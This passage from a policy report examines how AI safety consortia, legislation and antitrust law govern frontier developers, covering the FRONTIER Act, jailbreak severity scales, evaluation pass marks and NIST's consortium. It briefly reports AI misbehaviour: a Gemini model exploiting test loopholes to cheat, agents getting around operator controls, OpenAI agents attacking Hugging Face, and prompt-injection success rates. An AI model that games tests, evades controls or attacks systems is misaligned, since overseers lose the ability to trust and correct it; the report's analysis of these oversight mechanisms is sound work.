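None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation but did not endorse every recommendation.

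### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal law could apply the same duties across the United States. On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in the House (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, outlines duties that grow with the size of the developer. A "large frontier developer" would have to publish its plan for managing severe risks, report on new models before deploying them and have an independent auditor check every year that it follows the plan. A "very large" one would also face continuing assessment by licensed verification organisations, which would judge whether the plan is good enough. This extra assessment is important because a company could pass the annual audit by following a bad plan.

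Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for disobeying such an order at up to $10 million. A company that takes in $5 billion a year earns that much revenue in less than a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The power to suspend the model and the bill's criminal liability would matter more.

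*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a vote in December. By 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had relayed a report that Lori Trahan, the leading Democratic sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan, but President Trump could veto the bill.

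The two sponsors also have to settle what happens to state laws. Their original draft package would have overridden state rules on how developers build models, and the override would have lasted three years unless Congress extended it. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). Under her new version, Congress would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A state could then set stricter rules, and developers might face several sets of them.

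### Why a law might still need a consortium

Defenders of voluntary bodies reply that these bodies can act while legislators are still debating. Eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee in July, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Developers can change a shared test within weeks of discovering a new danger, and Congress rarely amends a statute that fast.

They also argue that a law requiring safe models needs a way to measure safety. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Systems in which several agents interact are harder still to test, because more things can change the result. A legislature that wrote today's methods into law could force developers to keep using bad tests after researchers had found better ones.

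The FRONTIER Act was drafted to avoid this. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, explains that the bill sets one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leaves the methods to competing licensed verifiers. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if its methods fail in practice. But the verifiers would still need to decide what counts as adequate, and a consortium's tests would be an obvious place to start. NIST's working groups and the evaluators behind AEF-1 could therefore shape a law that they have no power to enforce.

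The argument about measurement is much weaker against other parts of the law. Legislators do not need a mature science of evaluation to require that a developer report an escaped agent within 48 hours, save its training records, or let an auditor read them. They could make access and reporting compulsory now and wait for better tests before setting pass marks.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the auditor laws, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. Both could be right, because a legal duty may make a company that already wants to find its faults more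 defensive, while making one that wants only good publicity do some real testing.

### Rules that protect the companies that write them

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed over Washington's role. Critics who fear a cartel find this agreement suspicious, because companies rarely ask for rules that will hurt them more than their competitors.

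"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal analysis. The FTC shares responsibility for US antitrust enforcement. In business slang, a moat is something that protects a company from competitors. Ferguson was objecting to combining new rules with permission for the leading companies to coordinate, not to every shared safety test.

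Suppose a rule requires every developer to have a safety audit that costs $20 million a year, including staff, whatever the developer's size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the audit. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent and would probably give up. The large company might gain from the rule even if the audits made nobody safer.

Incumbents have also used standards bodies against rivals. The National Fire Protection Association, a private US organisation, writes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members considered allowing plastic tubing as an alternative to steel for protecting electrical wiring. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued Allied Tube, the largest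 US producer of steel tubing for wiring, and a jury found Allied Tube liable. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the company could not escape liability by treating the campaign as ordinary lobbying. The association could not order anyone to use steel, but its code affected who could sell tubing.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, raises a similar concern about the White House Accord. The six signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board committees, so they can meet its terms with little extra effort. If those terms later became law, these companies would have drafted the rules and shown compliance before anyone else had to, while smaller competitors would still need to build the same structures. This is a prediction about a later law, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* confirms that the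 accord itself carries no penalties.

California's panel wants developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could probably meet that requirement, but an open-weight developer could not. Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model, and they can't monitor or switch off other people's copies. A supporter of the rule would reply that it should prevent dangerous models that nobody can recall. The disagreement is then about how dangerous open-weight models are, and a consortium of companies that sell access to closed models is a poor judge of that.

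Not everyone who dislikes regulation thinks the accord shields large companies from competition. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, treated it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. A small company can refuse a voluntary standard, at least until customers or legislators insist on it.

Legislators can also write rules that cost small developers less. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, and one sponsor said it targets a handful of companies. This answers much of the complaint about cost but leaves a gap, because a developer with modest revenue can still publish a dangerous model.

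Incumbents could be sincere even though the rules would help them. Hassabis might want a testing body because he fears a disaster, and Google might also profit from it. Examining the rules themselves is a better check. They are less likely to serve as a barrier if small developers can run the tests for free and help set the pass marks.

### What US antitrust law lets rivals share

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An informal understanding can count as an agreement, so a consortium isn't exempt just because it can't give its members orders. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering justifications for them. They judge many other kinds of cooperation by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

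Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation. The Justice Department and the FTC offered some reassurance in 2014, when they jointly stated that properly designed sharing of information about computer attacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of a known attack and ways to defend against it, and did not offer the same reassurance about sharing prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans.

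Much of what AI developers want to exchange looks technical. Rivals can use a shared jailbreak to repair their own products without learning what the company that found it plans to sell. Sharing "capabilities of concern", another category in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, raises more concern because a new model's capabilities are also what customers pay for.

Mondaq places discussions of release timing, investment in training and the pace of development closer to an antitrust violation. A single company may slow down for safety. If five competitors agree to do so, customers have fewer new products to choose from, and a court might see the agreement as a restriction on output. No US court has yet decided how far a risk of catastrophe could justify such a restriction.

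Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, mentioned the 2014 statement and offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. The department is reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

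### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies that want an answer about a particular plan can ask for a business review, which usually works as follows:

1. The companies describe a plan that they have not yet carried out. They explain who will take part, what information they will exchange and how they will protect competition, and they supply supporting documents.
2. The antitrust division studies the plan. Its lawyers may ask for more information and talk to customers or competitors.
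3. The division replies with a letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It can also decline to take a position.
4. The division publishes the request and its reply, although the companies can ask it to withhold sensitive business information.

The Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for US electricity companies, used this process in 2000 for a plan to have the companies share information about threats to their computers and equipment. The plan barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future products, and the department replied that it did not intend to challenge the plan.

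A favourable letter covers only the conduct the companies described, and the department can change its mind. The letter doesn't stop a state or a private company from suing, although a court may find the department's reasoning persuasive. A private company that wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. AI developers that fear lawsuits from competitors may therefore still want an act of Congress.

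The process also helps with accountability because the request becomes public. Outsiders can find out what a consortium's members plan to tell each other, and a small developer can object before the plan begins.

### An agenda for five developers

Imagine that the five developers meet to discuss biological risks and that their lawyers review the agenda in advance. The lawyers might sort it like this, although a court would look closely at the facts of each case:

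| Agenda item | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a new jailbreak and the repair for it | Low | The information is technical and defensive, like the attack data in the 2014 statement |
| Pay jointly for a biological test that any developer can use | Low | It produces something useful, excludes nobody and leaves each company free to decide what to release |
| Share test results for unreleased models | Unclear | It may prevent harm, but it also reveals what a rival is about to sell |
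| Set a pass mark and issue a certificate | Unclear | It helps buyers judge safety, but it could exclude competitors that had no say in it |
| Agree that nobody will release a new model for three months | High | It directly limits what competing companies sell, even if each has a good reason to wait |

The developers could make sharing results less risky by sending them to an independent evaluator, which could warn everyone about a dangerous ability without naming the model or its release date. But the members would then know less about one another, which weakens the case for peer accountability. If the fifth developer had skipped its test, the evaluator might be the only one to notice.

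The certificate would be safer if small and open-weight developers could comment on the pass mark, take the test on the same terms and appeal a failure. Members should also be careful about making certification a condition of doing business with them. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal, but it left more room for such a claim where the group has market power or controls something competitors need. A consortium could come to control such a thing if its shared warnings became essential for safe development.

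The legal problem with the three-month pause is difficult to fix by changing the procedure, because the restriction is the purpose of the agreement. Each company could instead publish its own conditions for a release and follow them without promising the others anything. That would carry less legal risk, but the developers would again be relying on voluntary restraint.

### Where the objections conflict

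Advocates of binding law want developers to face serious penalties for failing a safety test, such as losing customers along with a certificate, or having the consortium hold back a dangerous model. Critics who worry about a cartel fear those penalties most. They would rather the consortium share attack data, publish its tests and let each company make its own decisions, which is roughly the arrangement that advocates of binding law consider too weak.

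State-made rules reduce the conflict, because companies that separately obey a law have not agreed to restrict competition. California's panel wants the state to set baseline standards for this sort of role, though its reason is that companies should not write their own rules. Smaller developers would still have to pay for audits, and the panel's suggested surcharge on auditors' fees, which would fund a public computing service, would raise the cost. Exempting small developers would save them the money, but a dangerous model could then fall outside the rules, which advocates of binding law would find hard to accept.

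## Who sets the evaluation criteria, and whether a member can fail them

In a voluntary consortium, the companies that want a safety certificate usually help to set its pass mark, which determines how demanding the certificate is. People disagree about whether those companies can write a test that some of them will fail. Optimists point out that developers know which tests are too easy and would find it hard to disown a test they helped to write. Sceptics reply that every developer will steer the group towards tests its own models pass.

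The voting rule can matter as much as the developers' honesty. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, where a higher score means more danger. The models score 12, 18, 25, 31 and 44 per cent, and the developers then have to agree on the highest score they will allow. If all five must consent, the developer with 44 can block any lower limit, and nobody fails. If a majority is enough, the three with the lowest scores can set the limit at 30 and fail the other two, who may suspect them of acting more to win customers than to reduce biological risk. Agreeing on the limit before anyone runs the test would reduce both problems, because no developer would yet know exactly how its model would score.

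### Models, developers and the consortium itself

Criteria for a model concern what it does, such as how often it helps with forbidden requests, while criteria for a developer concern the company's conduct. Even if the fifth developer's model got the best score on the biological test, the developer would still have broken its promise to run the test before release. Criteria for the consortium would show whether the joint work makes anyone safer, for instance by measuring how quickly members fix the flaws they report to each other.

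The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no common pass mark for its members' models. In a February 2026 report on cyber risks, it explained that each member has published its own framework and decides for itself whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient. A member can therefore fail only by its own judgement, unless outsiders have enough information to dispute that judgement.

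### How the number of attempts can fix the verdict

Even a pass mark that sounds strict can leave the result open if it doesn't set the number of attempts. Suppose a consortium decides that a model fails if a tester gets round its safeguards even once, and that a tester succeeds against one model in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 5 per cent chance of failing in one attempt and a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, chance of failing in 20.

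| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The model is the same in every row, so whoever sets the number of attempts can determine whether it passes. To have only a 5 per cent chance of failing a 20-attempt test, the developer would need a model on which only about one attempt in 390 succeeds. Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps making almost the same request may do worse.

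Published scores also depend on how many attacks a test allows. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent of the time. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, a single attack on the Nvidia model would work about 17 per cent of the time. A consortium that allowed a success rate of up to 20 per cent would therefore pass the Nvidia model if it tested with one attack, but fail it if it tested with 15.

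The choice of test questions adds more uncertainty. Jamison (2026) reported in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST had published guidance in February 2026 separating a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions in general. If the limit is 5 per cent, a model that gives dangerous answers to 3 of 100 test questions passes on those 100. But if they are a random sample, its true rate on similar questions in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. A consortium that wanted to be confident that the true rate was under the limit would have to fail the model or ask more questions.

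Developers often leave out details that readers need to check such choices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed developers' reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting standard whose drafters consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. Every report had room for improvement, and all were relatively weak on examples of the test material and on elicitation conditions, meaning what the testers did to bring out a model's full ability. This is modest evidence for the optimists, since companies contributed to a standard that no report fully met. But STREAM grades the reports rather than the safety of the models, so a developer could score well by describing a dangerous model clearly.

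### A NIST standard from proposal to use

One of the consortium's task groups works on NIST's "zero draft" of a testing standard. NIST describes how such a draft develops:

1. NIST proposes topics, asks for suggestions and chooses which to pursue.
2. It releases a concept paper or outline and takes comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body, whose members can still change it.

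If a standards body adopts a zero draft, organisations can use the resulting standard voluntarily. NIST calls the zero drafts its own proposals, so the consortium's members can influence the text but don't approve it. Dunietz's 2026 slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, list the consortium as one of four sources of input, alongside email, listening sessions and a working group on AI standards. Someone outside the consortium can therefore comment on a draft without signing a contract.

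Several groups commented on the testing outline on 12 September 2025. One was TechNet (2025), an industry association whose members include leading AI developers. Another was a coalition of more than 240 civil-rights and other national organisations, which commented in The Leadership Conference's *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025).

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a founding member of NIST's consortium, asked for separate guidance on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for advanced general-purpose models. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compared these models with software that detects pneumonia in X-rays. It is fairly easy to specify what a tester should check in the X-ray software, because its task is narrow and its risks are well understood, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose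 model might be able to do.

That is a good reason for separate guidance. But the FMF also asked NIST to base the guidance partly on the FMF's own technical reports, which record practices that have emerged among developers. If NIST agreed, the standard could measure the leading companies against what they already do. Such a standard would help expose a developer that did much less, but it would put little pressure on the leaders to do more.

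At the end of July 2026, NIST was still working from an outline of the testing draft. The first zero draft it released covered public documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST plans for the testing draft to give a general framework built on "organization-defined requirements" rather than focus on particular test methods. NIST's *Outline* put those methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. A developer could therefore follow the finished standard while choosing requirements that its model already meets.

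NIST takes a similar approach in another draft, TEVV-Athlon, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This flexibility is sensible for NIST's broad audience, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory need different tests, but it is much less useful for comparing six companies that sell similar models.

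*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. This would at least make it harder for a developer to change its criteria after seeing the results. A developer that had written "we will delay the release if the score exceeds 30" would have to explain why it released a model that scored 40.

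NIST can also run tests that companies haven't seen. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that NIST announced in July 2026. Developers submit models for testing on hidden data, which they can't use for training, and learn how their results compare with others'. But the scheme's first tasks, which cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, measure how well models perform and set no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

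Some of the government's newer work is closer to a test of developers' conduct. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, such as an agent getting around its operator's controls. The agencies recommend notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. A developer that restarted its agents without checking containment would clearly have failed to follow the practices. The agencies wrote the text, though ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that members of a consortium task group gave feedback on it.

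### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The FMF wrote rules in March 2025 for sharing the results of tests on whether AI could help someone misuse biology. It based them on discussions among experts, and they reflect its members' preliminary thinking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the information into three levels:

- The public should generally learn the research question, the broad methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. Reports should usually name the models and give an overall level of risk, before and after safeguards.
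- Trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers and other developers, may receive the full threat models, detailed methods and a closer interpretation of the results.
- Only parties that need it for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator and national-security officials, should receive details of how to exploit a particular model.

The FMF recommends withholding a model's name if evaluation results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It also recommends naming models that are already publicly available, so its advice is unclear when a released model has such a weakness. Evaluators may tell a trusted network that a model can be exploited, as long as they do not reveal which model or how. The other five members might therefore learn that someone's safeguards had failed without knowing whom to question.

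This secrecy makes sense because naming a model with an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. The FMF would allow wider sharing once the developer has repaired the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. Fellow members could then judge the failure, provided they were told about it. Some of the experts also argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need to check that claim. However, the tiers set a standard for reporting and do not define which test results are bad enough to count as a failure.

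### The severity scale for jailbreaks

The FMF's newer criteria do rank results. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of a scale for jailbreaks that make a model help with computer attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing models and tools.
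- Capability scope measures how many different kinds of task it works for.
- Ease of deployment measures how little skill and human effort an attacker needs to use it.
- Ease of discovery measures how easily someone could find it.

The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other three can move the rating, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability cannot be rated critical just because it is easy to find.

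The FMF invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. It also plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic, an FMF member, published in July. Tom's Hardware noted the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the FMF's draft. If it did, the other members would have reason to check whether the scale suits Anthropic's models especially well, though Anthropic's involvement would not make the scale a bad one.

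Anthropic developed its July draft with industry partners and feedback from the government, to give developers and governments a consistent way to discuss how serious a jailbreak is. The draft adds four similar scores to give a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This prevents a company from calculating a high level and then arguing it down, although the company could still argue for lower scores on the four components.

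The FMF's scale rates jailbreaks, so a developer does not fail it by having a critical one, and every developer will probably have some. The scale would become a test of developers if members agreed, for example, to fix critical jailbreaks within a week and tell each other when they missed that deadline.

### Dangerous compared with what

The baseline for the FMF's scale moves as existing tools and models improve. Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Its draft would have given a severe rating to a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

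Judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do makes sense for deciding what to repair, since attackers gain little from one that only gives them what they already have. Using the same test to decide whether a model is safe enough to release is riskier. Suppose six developers each have a model that would give attackers the same substantial help. The first model released would add a lot to what attackers can do, so it would fail. If its developer released it anyway, the other five would pass, because they would add almost nothing to what attackers could get from the first. Each developer would have an incentive to wait for another to go first, and afterwards the test would restrain none of them.

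The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had asked NIST's testing standard to cover this kind of comparison, which the FMF calls marginal risk. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the FMF called the choice of baseline an open question and added that decisions about acceptable risks and benefits require public discussion and input from diverse groups. A consortium could reduce the problem by publishing each result against two baselines, one fixed on a particular date and one updated as the market changes.

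NIST will face the same choice in its work on uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using an AI model. On 24 November, NIST's testing centre asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift. The result of an uplift study depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. The model will look more helpful if that group has only a library than if it has last year's best model.

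### AILuminate: grades with and without names

MLCommons is a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that builds shared tests for AI. Its AILuminate benchmark is the clearest example of a consortium grading its own members' products. The first full version, released in December 2024, measured how often language models gave harmful answers to prompts in 12 categories, and graded them from "Poor" to "Excellent". In the published results, small models from Google and Microsoft were "Very Good", while Meta's largest Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4o were "Good". Google, Microsoft and Meta all belonged to MLCommons, so one member received a lower grade than two others. The only "Poor" grade in that round went to OLMo, a research model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

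A later version tests models against jailbreaks. MLCommons keeps the same grading rules, applies a range of attacks and measures the "resilience gap", meaning how much worse a model does under attack than in ordinary use. The test is clearly not too easy, since MLCommons found that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system was "Excellent" and three were "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than a reference system.

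This time MLCommons withheld the names. It could reasonably have wanted to avoid embarrassing companies with an early version of a test, or pointing attackers towards the weakest model. But a customer who reads that most of the systems did badly cannot tell which to avoid, and the members cannot press a company to improve unless MLCommons privately identifies it to them.

In February 2026, with version 0.7, MLCommons (2026) prioritized building attacks that others can audit and reproduce. Such attacks would answer one of the better objections to publishing names, because a company that disputed its grade could ask someone else to rerun the test. MLCommons can defend withholding names now because the test is immature, but it will lose that justification once the test matures.

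| Criteria | Who wrote them | Who applies them | Who sees the result | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF reporting tiers | The FMF, after discussions among experts | Whoever reports the test | Depends on how sensitive it is | Not set out |
| FMF severity scale | The FMF | Developers and security researchers | Not set out | Nothing; it ranks jailbreaks |
| AILuminate jailbreak test, v0.5 | MLCommons | MLCommons | The public, without names | A low grade |
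| NIST testing draft | NIST, then a standards body | Each organisation | Not set out | Missing requirements the organisation chose |

### When different people run the same test

Two honest testers can disagree about the same model. The international network of AI safety institutes, which several governments launched in November 2024, has run joint exercises to study this problem. In the first, a pilot for larger exercises, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its multilingual ability.

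In the second exercise, institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also compared an AI model's grading of the answers with that of human reviewers, and the two sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. A developer near a pass mark could therefore pass or fail depending on the grader. Because the institutes mostly worked in different languages, a gap between two results could come from the model, the translation or the reviewers. The exercise therefore cannot show how far two institutes would differ on the same test.

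The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes concentrated on how to test agents and made little attempt to rank the models. Government scientists were still working out the method together, so a consortium that lets each member test itself should expect the results to be hard to compare. Members could find out how large the differences are with little effort by swapping a sample of answers and grading each other's.

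The time a tester gets also affects the result. A tester with less time can make fewer attempts, so a developer can improve its chances of passing by giving access late. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, far short of the AEF-1 guideline, and NPR reported that it also reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

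### Has a member ever failed?

Outside organisations have published poor results for named models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, published a minimal standard for safeguards in July 2026 and reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did badly on it while two other leading models held up (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026)). Google, which makes Gemini, belongs to the FMF.

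Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies. iAfrica reported that on Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent of cases on a test of whether models exploit loopholes to get a good score. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal, because a company that could choose its own could enter each model only in tests where it expected a good result.

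Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Nvidia's own open model came last on prompt injection, a test the company did not help develop. Working with Nvidia didn't stop Gray Swan from publishing this very bad result.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has not announced anything comparable. No title in a September 2026 copy of its *Publications* suggests that it has graded its members or set criteria for judging its own work. MLCommons, the NIST consortium and the AI Evaluator Forum are not known to have published such criteria for themselves either. These groups could do so without a science of AI safety by setting a target that anyone can check, as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team did. For example, the FMF could promise that members will fix, within 30 days, 90 per cent of the critical jailbreaks they share, and publish the actual percentage each year.

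A published case of a member failing would make it easier to settle whether members can write a test they might fail. The consortium would need to fix the test, the number of attempts and the limit in advance, run the test on every member's models, and name a member that fell short. AILuminate's 2024 grades come close, but "Good" is not a failing grade. A single failure would answer the sceptics' strongest claim, though it would not show that the limit was strict enough.

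If no member ever fails, the members may be very careful or the test may be too easy. A consortium can find out which by running the same test on models whose safeguards are known to be weak. If those models also pass, the test is too easy.

NIST publishes the suggestions it receives on a draft, so readers can find out which company asked for a change. After 21 December, the FMF could likewise publish the comments on its severity scale, along with ratings of the same ten old jailbreaks under the draft and final versions. If the ratings fell, outsiders could then ask who had wanted lower ratings.

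## Who reviews the governing protocols and conduct under them

A consortium has to check both whether members follow its rules and whether the rules still make sense, since a developer can fully comply with a bad rule and a group can drop a good one because too many members were breaking it.

Rules go out of date partly because the risks change. Many early promises about testing concerned finished models that a company was about to release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have stopped them. Rules also go out of date as membership changes, because new members may work in ways the founders never considered.

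But a review can also weaken a duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for managing catastrophic risks, used to require new evaluations every three months. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round three days late. In October 2024 it disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testing produces worse results. That may well be true, but a company that extends a deadline after missing it also makes another breach less likely by relaxing the requirement.

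Small changes can also add up. If the five developers in the earlier example agree to 30 days of testing before each release, and cut the period by a tenth at each annual review, it will be about 18 days after five reviews. Nobody would notice the total reduction without comparing the current rule with the original.

The default when members cannot agree also matters. If the testing rule expires unless all five developers renew it, any one of them can end it by refusing to vote. If the rule instead stays in force until a majority changes it, a developer that wants to end it has to persuade two others.

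### How the AI Safety Institute Consortium changed its purpose

When NIST founded the consortium, it promised in the Federal Register (2023) that much of the research would concern "safer, more trustworthy AI systems". It asked applicants for expertise in at least one of 17 fields. By October 2026, it listed 11. It had dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), human-AI cooperation, and methods for studying AI in its social setting. It had added security vulnerabilities, so some red teaming may continue under another name.

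The members' contract began to change long before the public announcement. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it wanted and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST convene the consortium to create a new measurement science that would promote AI development. Ten months later, NIST described the consortium's purpose in almost the same words, and FedScoop attributed the new name and scope to the plan.

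There is little public evidence that NIST consulted anyone about the consortium's new purpose. On 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) briefed its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers, and listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its coming work. It asked the advisers how to involve outside organisations in AI development and adoption, but not whether the consortium's scope should change. NIST may have asked members privately. It has consulted the public on other AI topics, and the same briefing mentioned a comment period on its draft guidance for automated evaluations and about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents.

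NIST announced the change in the Federal Register on 29 May. In the notice's summary, NIST (2026) cited a 2020 law on AI research, a January 2025 executive order and the Action Plan as its grounds. There, it also invited organisations to apply to join but did not ask for comments on the new scope. US agencies must usually take public comments before issuing binding regulations, but a research consortium's purpose is not a regulation.

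The new scope is much wider. NIST wants the consortium to continue some of its earlier work and also promote the use of American AI. PolicyRisk lists 13 areas of work, including healthcare, agriculture, forensic science and data centre security. The list also includes chemical and biological risks, so safety is still part of the consortium's work even though the word is no longer in its title.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but their contracts had to change. The Federal Register summary said NIST might ask them to sign amendments, while NIST's press release said they must. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active agreement. Its instructions explain how to correct a misspelt name or replace the lead researcher, but not how to object to the new purpose or what happens to a member that declines to sign, which might keep its old agreement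 or have to leave. NIST's limits on public statements would also make it hard for a member that signed reluctantly to explain why.

NIST can reasonably defend the consortium's change of purpose, because it is a government laboratory, an elected government set its priorities, and no member has a right to keep it working on a particular subject. But the original members lent their names and expertise for the earlier purpose, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them accepted the new one. Outsiders also cannot easily follow what replaced the old work, because NIST gives the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

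### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

Anthropic did not need anyone else's approval to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the previous version, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

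In its old policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0.

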